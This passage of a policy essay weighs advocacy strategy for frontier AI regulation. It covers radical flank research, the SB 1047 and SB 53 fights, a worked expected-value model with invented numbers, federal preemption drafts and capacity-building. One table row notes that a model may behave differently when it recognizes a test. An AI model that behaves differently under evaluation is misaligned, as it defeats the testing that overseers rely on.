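In six survey experiments that a political scientist published in 2017, people judged policies rather than protest groups, and demands did matter. When the options included an extreme proposal, mainstream policies on the same side looked more centrist and gained support. A legislature considering both a licensing bill and a reporting bill is in a similar position, except that lobbyists will be telling its members that the reporting bill leads to licensing.

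Other researchers have found no such benefit from radical tactics. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, an experiment with 8,001 French adults, extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. They also reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and the most extreme protests reduced it most. Feinberg and colleagues had found similar damage to a movement's cause in five of six experiments in *The activist's dilemma* (2020).

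*They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people, may explain part of the disagreement. A radical flank increased support for the moderate group, but only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals.

### Protests outside the laboratory

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Over the two weeks between surveys, support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the study in a scientific journal in 2024 as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*.

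The link was weak. On the survey's scales, average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, a third of the total rise in support. A United Nations climate conference took place at the same time and may account for much of the rest. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies, so the protests may have helped a moderate organization without helping its proposals.

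In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) describe survey evidence for the radical flank effect as very small. They found that Just Stop Oil did not turn the public against climate policy, and that it helped force politicians to address its main demand, an end to new oil and gas licences. The demand was unusually specific, which may have helped, although newspapers wrote more about the disruption than about the reasons for it.

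Even where a radical flank helps, the benefit may not last. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When the press had recently written more about the radical group Last Generation, articles became more favorable to the moderate group Fridays for Future. Comments also became more favorable in left-leaning outlets, but less favorable in right-leaning ones. The researchers found this pattern over 30 days but not over longer periods, and a campaign for a law usually takes years.

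SB 1047's supporters lobbied and testified without using violence, so the best-known evidence for a positive radical flank effect is a poor guide to how a defeated bill affects smaller demands.

### Did the defeat of SB 1047 make SB 53 possible?

Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode, believes SB 1047 helped SB 53. Encode cosponsored the first bill and later worked on the second. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Sneha Revanur on how a small team of activists...* (2026), she argues that SB 1047 made California's legislators familiar with the idea of regulating frontier models and gave Encode a working relationship with Wiener's office and experience of building a coalition. In her account, it also got the attention of Newsom, who said the bill had "created its own weather system" and then appointed the expert group whose advice shaped SB 53.

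Revanur adds that the advocates who had learned from the first fight got SB 53 to cover models that companies use only internally. This matters because a developer's most capable model may not be on sale.

The interview's summary even claims that SB 1047 "had to fail" for SB 53 to succeed. But if Newsom had signed SB 1047, California would have had a stronger law and little need for SB 53. A fairer test is to imagine that Wiener had proposed a transparency law in 2024 instead. Newsom might have signed it a year earlier than he signed SB 53. Or he might have vetoed it, since he would not have had the experts' report or a stricter bill to compare it with.

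Others think the fight did lasting harm. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suspects it helped turn JD Vance and Senator Ted Cruz against AI regulation and made Democrats such as Newsom and Pelosi more reluctant to act. The industry has also organized since then. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, had raised $125 million by the time of Revanur's interview. Andreessen Horowitz, which fought SB 1047, is one of its main backers. Within eight months of the veto, Republicans in Congress proposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

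Both developments had other causes, although the timing is suggestive. 80,000 Hours quotes Revanur as saying that some of the fund's organizers had already built a similar fund for the cryptocurrency industry, whose candidates won about 90% of their races in 2024. They had the method and some of the donors before SB 1047. The drive for preemption also had other targets, and President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws gave Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination as its example. That drive later helped supporters of regulation too, by bringing Representative Obernolte into negotiations.

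Both accounts may be partly true, but some evidence could help weigh them. Some California legislators first took office in December 2024, so they had never voted on SB 1047. If the fight over that bill prepared the legislature, returning members should have supported SB 53 more readily than newcomers from the same party and similar districts. Newsom's staff could also say whether he would have appointed the experts if there had been no bill to veto.

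Donors on the other side could say when and why they decided to give. It would also help to know whether Leading the Future spends as heavily against sponsors of light reporting laws as against sponsors of strict ones. If it does, a smaller first ask would probably not have kept the industry from spending. Other states are less useful for comparison because their legislators could all see what had happened in California.

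For now, the evidence that SB 1047 helped is stronger than the evidence that it hurt. The veto led directly to the report, and the report to SB 53. The public record supports this part of Revanur's account, though she has an obvious reason to believe that her group's defeated bill was worthwhile. The evidence of harm is mostly timing and the impressions of people who follow politics closely.

### How much should advocates ask for?

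In 2025 Soares argued that many people who fear human extinction talk to legislators about smaller dangers, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, because they think these are easier to accept. He thinks this wastes time that advocates may not have, confuses legislators who are trying to understand the problem, and makes advocates less believable when they come back a year later with their real concern. By his account, congressional staff had been receptive to that concern since 2023.

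Soares made the same criticism of SB 1047, whose wording he thought implied that annual safety reports could deal with the danger. He had advised aiming the bill openly at the threat of extinction. As he remembers it, he expected this to make the bill less likely to pass but better for public debate.

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and that he could not see who would have switched from opposition to support. He also thought SB 1047 was good on its merits. In his view, Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable.

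Another participant in the discussion questioned whether a modest ask is misleading. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% may think that a badly designed halt to AI development would make matters worse. That person can't honestly call for a halt without explaining in detail which kind they mean. Soares's criticism applies to people who hide a view, but advocates who ask for less may believe less is needed.

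Trevor Levin, who has worked on AI policy at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued for smaller asks in 2024. He had the impression that the most effective people in Washington look for small wins that are useful in themselves and leave less to ask for next time. Busy officials judge a proposal partly by whether its supporters seem credible, so an extreme one can discredit its supporters' allies too. It can also unite opponents who would otherwise have ignored the issue.

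Levin's example of a useful small win was the 2023 federal reporting requirement, which he expected officials to expand later. Instead, it was revoked in 2025.

Levin also described a single article having both kinds of radical flank effect. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Levin often heard people mention this. Sometimes it seemed to make milder proposals look reasonable, but other people cited it as proof that nobody should listen to those who worried about AI.

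One critic of Levin's view asked 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings with advocates. They complained about people who were uninformed or had no specific request, and none complained that an idea was too radical. This is useful evidence, although officials who found the ideas absurd may have declined to meet. Another critic, with long experience in Washington, pointed out that Congress now passes few bills and that those few tend to be large. Small measures can still become law as part of a large bill, such as the annual defense bill.

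Much of the disagreement depends on how much time a campaign has. Levin accepted that if there is no time to build on small wins, a 2% chance of an adequate policy is worth taking. But he thought that even a campaign with only five years would do better to win something in 2024 and something more in 2026.

Advocates can also ask for a small measure and admit that it is inadequate, an approach that worked in the carbon tax experiments. But opponents may quote the admission. If a group backs a reporting law and openly wants a halt, opponents can easily describe the law as the first step towards a halt.

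### Can organizations divide the work?

Groups that want a halt have often supported smaller measures. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A year earlier it had supported SB 1047, which contained no such ban. The protest group PauseAI has campaigned over voluntary safety-testing commitments, which it accused Google DeepMind of breaking. Soares, however, was less enthusiastic about SB 1047. He commended Wiener for putting a bill forward but judged its overall effect to be somewhere between neutral and quite bad.

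As a compromise, some organizations could demand a halt while others negotiate over reports and audits. Levin thought an ideal movement might include both. The door-in-the-face research gives this little support because the technique failed when a second person made the smaller request. Any benefit would have to come from the contrast between the organizations, and the Austrian experiment suggests that the moderates would need to criticize the radicals to benefit. Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents can weaken the contrast by persuading the public that the two are one group. Leading the Future has $125 million it could spend on such persuasion, while PauseAI has spent about $600,000 since 2023.

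An organization that thinks a halt would be a mistake can honestly criticize the radicals. But one that privately wants a halt would have to attack an ally for stating a view it shares, which is the kind of behavior Soares objects to. Dividing the work therefore meets both sides' concerns only if the organizations really disagree.

Groups with large demands may also contribute public pressure. PauseAI reports that a member of the European Parliament agreed with its concerns but told the group she could not act without public support. If many legislators are in her position, a protest group could help the negotiators even if no legislator takes up the group's own proposal.

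Encode made both the larger demand, SB 1047, and the smaller one, SB 53. After losing on SB 1047, it kept its relationship with Wiener's office and helped negotiate SB 53 the next year. This is some evidence that a failed large ask does not ruin an organization's credibility. But SB 1047 had passed both houses of the legislature and did not even require a license, so Encode's experience may not apply to a group that asks for a halt.

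## How can a campaign choose its first ask?

A modest law that will probably pass can be a better first ask than a strong one that will probably fail, even if it slightly reduces the chance of getting the strong one later. This isn't true if the modest law would achieve nothing by itself. The law's wording also affects whether stronger rules can follow, since some clauses leave room for them while others, especially bans on stricter state laws, block them. A campaign with little time should care more about what its first law would do by itself and less about what might follow.

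### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a campaign wants strong regulation of frontier AI, such as licensing, in time to prevent a disaster. Getting it in time is worth 1, and getting nothing is worth 0. All numbers here are invented.

If the campaign asks for the strong regime now, it has a 0.10 chance of success. If it fails, there is a 0.15 chance that the strong regime passes later anyway, with nothing else in place. Asking for the strong regime first is therefore worth

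$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.15 = 0.235.$$

A staged ask, such as a reporting law, has a 0.70 chance of passing. Alone it is worth 0.15, perhaps because companies that must publish their safety plans become a little more careful. The strong regime then follows in time with chance $q$, which brings the total to 1. If the staged law fails, the later chance of the strong regime is again 0.15. The staged ask is worth

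$$0.70\,[\,q + 0.15(1-q)\,] + 0.30 \times 0.15 = 0.15 + 0.595q,$$

so it is the better choice if $q$ is above about 0.14.

That is slightly less than 0.15, the chance of the strong regime when no staged law passes. The staged ask can therefore be the better choice without any ratchet effect, and even with a little lock-in. The campaign gives up a 0.10 chance of the strong regime now in exchange for a 0.70 chance of something worth 0.15, and the two are nearly equal in value.

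If the staged law does nothing by itself, $q$ has to exceed about 0.27, almost double the chance without the law. Someone who thinks reporting rules are useless in themselves therefore has reason to ask for them first only if they believe the rules would make a stronger law much more likely later.

| Effect of the staged law | $q$ | Worth of the staged ask if the law alone is worth 0.15 | Worth if the law alone is worth nothing |
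|---|---|---|---|
| Ratchet | 0.30 | 0.329 | 0.255 |
| No effect | 0.15 | 0.239 | 0.150 |
| Lock-in | 0.05 | 0.180 | 0.080 |

Asking for the strong regime first is worth 0.235 in every row.

A deadline reduces $q$ because a second law takes time, but it also reduces the chance that a strong regime passes later without a staged law. If the deadline is so close that only a law passed now can help, asking for the strong regime is worth 0.10 and the staged ask is worth $0.70 \times 0.15 = 0.105$, so the choice depends on what the staged law does alone. Two campaigners who agree about the politics can still choose differently if one thinks a reporting law would prevent some disasters and the other thinks it would prevent none.

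### What the model leaves out

The campaign in the model asks only once. If it could lose on the strong regime and still have a 0.70 chance of winning the staged law, starting with the strong regime would always be better. Encode followed this order with SB 1047 and SB 53. But a defeat takes time and may provoke opponents. If a defeat cut the staged law's chance to 0.35, starting with the staged law would be better whenever $q$ was above about 0.26.

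The model also assumes that the strong regime would work. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as a law that did not last. Congress wrote it for home taping, and personal computers soon made it mostly obsolete. If a strong AI regime passed now had a 30% chance of being equally useless, asking for it first would be worth 0.205, and $q$ would need to exceed only about 0.09 for the staged ask to be the better choice.

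Sometimes a campaign doesn't have to choose. A group that works mainly for licensing can announce its support for a reporting bill while giving up almost nothing, provided the two bills aren't competing for the same votes. It does have to choose when both bills need the same staff, sponsor or committee time.

A campaign also can't choose from every bill it can imagine. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, criticized writers who wanted laws against catastrophic AI risks but opposed both SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. They objected to vague terms and to state enforcers' limited resources. Salib replied that these objections apply to almost any law, and that the average AI bill was much worse. In the terms of the model, the critics were comparing a real bill with an ideal one without estimating the ideal one's chance of passing. Salib's argument is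 weaker when a modest law bars later improvements, a problem he did not have to consider in New York.

### Clauses that could help the next law

Campaigners can't measure $q$ in advance, but they may be able to raise it by writing the first law differently.

The clearest way to choose a first ask is to pick one that leaves other legislatures free to go further. Illinois could require outside audits because the laws in California and New York did not apply there. Congress took that freedom from the states on spam when the CAN-SPAM Act overrode California's stricter law.

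Another is to let an agency write detailed rules. In 2013 the FTC used such a power to extend children's privacy protection to tracking across websites, without returning to Congress. The EPA had rulemaking power under the 1976 chemicals law but could hardly use it, because the law made each restriction so difficult to justify. The agency also has to be able to do the job. Bullock notes that New York's RAISE Act gives some rulemaking power to the state's Department of Financial Services, but doubts that a New York financial regulator could supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

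A first law can also pay for expert staff, though Britain's experience suggests that this doesn't reliably lead to legislation. Winter and Bullock estimate that Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, CAISI, yet by the end of 2025 ministers had not introduced the frontier AI bill they had promised. Expertise may matter more once a law exists. The Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, would have funded CAISI. Its successor, the July FRONTIER Act, gave the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and required three sets of rules within 180 days, but authorized no money for the office.

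Thresholds that an agency can update would help a law keep up with the technology. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. Winter and Bullock put the cost of the final training run for its base model at under $6 million. The legislature would have had to pass another bill to cover DeepSeek's model. An earlier version of SB 1047 had a definition that was easier to update, and Winter and Bullock think legislators added the fixed cost threshold to reassure startups.

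The direction in which a law's thresholds can be updated also matters. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July FRONTIER Act would have let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. It gave no power to lower them, so an update could only have excused developers from the law. If better methods let companies train dangerous models with less computing power, the Under Secretary could not have lowered the threshold to cover those models.

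Scheduled reviews have a weaker record. The FTC's surveys of websites led it to ask for a privacy law, but Congress did not pass one. After a review makes its recommendation, the campaign still has to win the vote. If funding expires at the same time, opponents can use the deadline too, as chemical companies did with EPA's fees in 2026.

Triggers avoid the second vote by adding duties automatically when a specified event happens, such as a model passing a test of dangerous abilities. Europe's REACH regulation requires more safety data from a company as it makes or imports more tons of a chemical each year. The Montreal Protocol went further and let its members tighten the limits themselves. Tonnage is easy to measure, but METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure".

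The July FRONTIER Act had a weaker trigger. A licensed assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have been free to take no action.

Opponents can also see what these clauses do, so each one may lose votes. Suppose a set of these clauses raises $q$ from 0.15 to 0.25. In the model, the set is worth including unless it cuts the staged law's chance of passing from 0.70 to below about 0.42. Campaigners could therefore accept losing some support over a clause that really helps, but a scheduled review probably isn't worth losing much support.

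### The bargain in the Great American AI Act

Bullock called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but concluded that as written it would do more harm than good because of its effect on state laws.

The draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It exempted laws that apply generally. It also exempted "post-deployment activities", in a clause Bullock found somewhat opaque. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody knows exactly how courts would read it.

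Bullock expected judges to read "specifically regulating" more narrowly than "relating to" but more broadly than "expressly", the word used in CAN-SPAM. When Congress overrides state laws "relating to" a subject, it overrides almost any state law connected to that subject. "Expressly" is much narrower, because a judge only has to check what the state law says on its face. For "specifically regulating", Bullock thought judges would probably ask what the state law does in practice.

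He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court decided that the sales ban in effect did that. Similarly, a state probably couldn't get around the AI draft by banning the sale of models because of how they were trained.

The draft also defined development broadly. It included setting the goals of training, training and fine-tuning a model, and deciding whether the model was safe enough to release. Bullock worked out what this would mean for laws already on the books:

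| State measure | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | Overridden |
| Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes | Almost certainly overridden |
| Colorado's SB 189, the lighter replacement for its law on algorithmic bias | Almost certainly overridden |
| Some California privacy rules on automated decisions | Almost certainly overridden |
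| Child safety rules for chatbots, such as Idaho's | Unclear, because they bind operators but may require changes in training |
| Laws that apply generally | Kept |

Some supporters of the draft believed it would override only the three frontier laws. Bullock would have accepted that, because federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents would have replaced state rules on the same subjects. But groups that had won child safety laws would have lost some of them to a bill with no child safety provisions, so they had strong reason to oppose it.

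He worried more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. He expected AI's dangers to become harder to deny, and states to pass measures that were politically impossible in 2026. Congress is much slower than the states, so he feared that a good but inadequate framework could stay in place indefinitely. The three-year limit would have reduced this risk unless Congress renewed it.

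The model can show roughly how much a ceiling on state law matters. Suppose that after a federal reporting law, Congress has a 0.10 chance of passing a strong regime and a large state has an independent 0.12 chance. The chance that at least one acts is about 0.21, above the 0.14 that a staged ask needs. A ceiling on state law leaves only the 0.10 from Congress, which is below that threshold. But if the federal law alone were worth 0.25 instead of 0.15, $q$ would need to exceed only about 0.03, and accepting the ceiling could still be worthwhile. The 0.25 would have to count only what the federal law adds beyond the state laws it removes.

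Bullock still wanted a bill for a similar reason. Without one, he expected the executive branch to keep handling dangerous models case by case, as it had with Fable 5, under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. He also thought serious regulation would eventually have to come from the federal government, which has far more expertise than any state and is responsible for national security. Even if the Commerce Department did little with its new powers at first, it would already have them when the government began to take the risks more seriously. He asked the sponsors to narrow the ceiling and strengthen the federal powers.

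His proposed changes included better protection for whistleblowers. The draft protected employees who reported violations of federal law, whom state laws such as California's already protected. It did not protect someone who reported a serious danger that was legal, which is a large gap because few laws apply to the industry.

The sponsors did narrow the ceiling from the June version. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, while preserving laws that protect minors and rules on how people use AI. That was close to the exchange Bullock had said he could accept. But this ceiling had no expiry date, and it was potentially much more damaging than the June version for campaigners who wanted states to keep strengthening their frontier laws.

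### The case for one set of federal rules

The sponsors wanted uniform standards, and they had a good case. A company that sells one model nationwide must satisfy the strictest state, so legislators in Sacramento can in effect decide how much risk people in Ohio should accept. Salib attributes a version of this objection to Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws. Filing several overlapping reports on one incident can also take up a company's time without making anyone safer.

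A federal law may last longer if both parties have to defend it. Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Jung also thought that Congress could override state AI laws only through a bipartisan compromise, despite President Trump's demand for a single federal standard (*Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026).

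Winter and Bullock agree that the federal government should eventually have the main responsibility for frontier models. But in April 2026 they called the burden of conflicting state rules "almost purely hypothetical". The three state laws share much of their text, and a company that reported every incident within 24 hours would meet all their deadlines. The complaint about state rules would become much stronger if California passed the temporary ban on self-improving AI that its legislators introduced in December. Several leading developers are based in California, so a single state would decide whether they could do an important kind of research there.

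Congress can still override state laws after such a problem appears. Winter and Bullock want it to choose a federal policy on one subject and then override the state laws on that subject. They claim that the United States has always preempted state rules on new technologies this way. Congress would have to act repeatedly, though, and they note that it enacted only 27 laws in 2023. They answer that it can put the federal rule and the matching preemption in the same bill.

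Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, wanted a broader trade. He expected voters to care more and more about jobs and children, which would reduce the influence of both supporters of frontier safety laws and their usual opponents. He therefore urged the two sides to make a deal before the 2026 elections. Congress would override state laws on frontier safety and several other subjects, and in exchange pass narrow but strong safety rules. He thought writing SB 53 into federal law would not be enough to persuade safety advocates, and suggested at least light testing before release.

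Leicht doubted that alarming incidents would create much demand for frontier safety laws. In 2026 they seem to have done so, and by December members of Congress were proposing stronger powers than he had asked for, without overriding stricter state laws. Advocates who waited got a better opening offer but no law. Leicht also warned that a bill backed only by Democrats would probably fail in the Senate, and Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard. If that happens quickly, waiting will have been the better choice. Otherwise, the June draft may look like a missed opportunity.

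ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that, in such deals, a weak federal law should override no state rules, and even a strong one should override only those it directly replaces. ARI also wants government officials to check developers until a healthy market of private auditors exists, and then hand some of that work to the auditors.

### Asking for capacity first

A campaign can also choose its first ask by what it would let a future government do. Winter and Bullock base their whole strategy on this. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now but spend almost without limit on the people, information and legal powers needed to regulate well later. They argue that if AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted can be worth its cost to taxpayers.

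The possible first measures differ considerably in what they would make available:

| First ask | What it makes possible later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of safety plans | Outsiders can compare companies and identify the careless ones | A company can publish a vague plan |
| Notice of large training runs | A regulator knows whom a licensing rule would affect | Knowing about a run prevents nothing |
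| Incident reporting | Legislators get evidence of real dangers | The first serious incident may come too late |
| Whistleblower protection | Officials learn of dangers that companies don't report | Someone has to be willing to speak |
| Government testing | A later law can use the results to decide which models to restrict | A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test |
| Security standards | Thieves are less likely to put a dangerous model beyond control | Stopping a determined government is very difficult |
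| Hiring and funding | An agency can run any of the other programs | Experts can earn far more at AI companies |

Security belongs on this list because a developer that finds its new model is dangerous can delay the release, but it can't stop a government that has already copied the weights from using them as it likes. Winter and Bullock propose voluntary federal security standards, which agencies could make a condition of grants and contracts.

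For hiring, they suggest a reserve of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. They would also extend whistleblower protection. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address those risks, so an engineer who notices something alarming in another team's work may not qualify.

These measures place little burden on companies. Winter and Bullock write that the reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would require about five companies to send an email every few months. Companies that commented on the rule wanted changes but did not object to the basic idea.

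Events soon gave the strategy some support. Winter and Bullock warned in April 2026 that an unprepared government might later regulate clumsily or too harshly. In June the Commerce Department improvised a response using export law, and Anthropic shut down two models for all users. Better-prepared officials might have found a narrower remedy or decided sooner that they did not need one.

One objection is that a government with more power to regulate will use it too readily. Winter and Bullock reply that testing staff and whistleblower laws are hard to abuse, and that elected officials should supervise the agencies. They left broader emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could use these to punish companies it disliked. This makes the package harder to abuse, but an agency could have excellent evidence that a model was dangerous and still have no lawful way to stop it.

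People who want a halt to AI development also object that they don't have years to spend on preparation. Winter and Bullock answer that these people should support capacity-building anyway while they campaign for more, because a treaty against frontier AI has no realistic chance of passing soon. A group can do both if support only means signing a letter, but a small group with two lobbyists still has to choose which ask they will work on.

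### When time is short

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's tasks mostly involve software.

At that rate, the horizon would double five times, a 32-fold increase, during an 18-month phase-in like the one in the SAFE AI Act. Public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If the trend continued, models could do tasks of about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work, by the time the rules took effect. The Great American AI Act would have stopped states from responding for three years, long enough for ten doublings. The trend may slow, and danger does not rise in direct proportion to task length,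 but a law that lists particular tests could be out of date before it applies.

Agencies need some of that time to hire people and write rules. A staged ask can allow for this, as the SAFE AI Act does, by giving officials a narrow power to stop a model at once and leaving the detailed standards for later.

Short deadlines also weaken some routes from a first law to a second more than others. New audit firms may need years to become a political force, and a campaign can't wait for a dozen states to copy one another. An incident report can change legislators' minds within weeks, and a trigger can take effect without another vote. Capacity falls in between. Winter and Bullock expect capacity to take years to build, which is a reason to start early, but they accept that preparation won't be enough if severe dangers are already appearing.

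Most campaigners don't know how long they have. Suppose there is an even chance that only a law passed now can help, and that otherwise the model's original numbers apply. If the staged law is worth 0.15 alone, $q$ in the slower case has to exceed about 0.13, almost the same as before. If it is worth nothing alone, $q$ has to exceed about 0.41, up from 0.27. So uncertainty about the deadline matters most to people who expect a modest law to do nothing until a stronger one passes.
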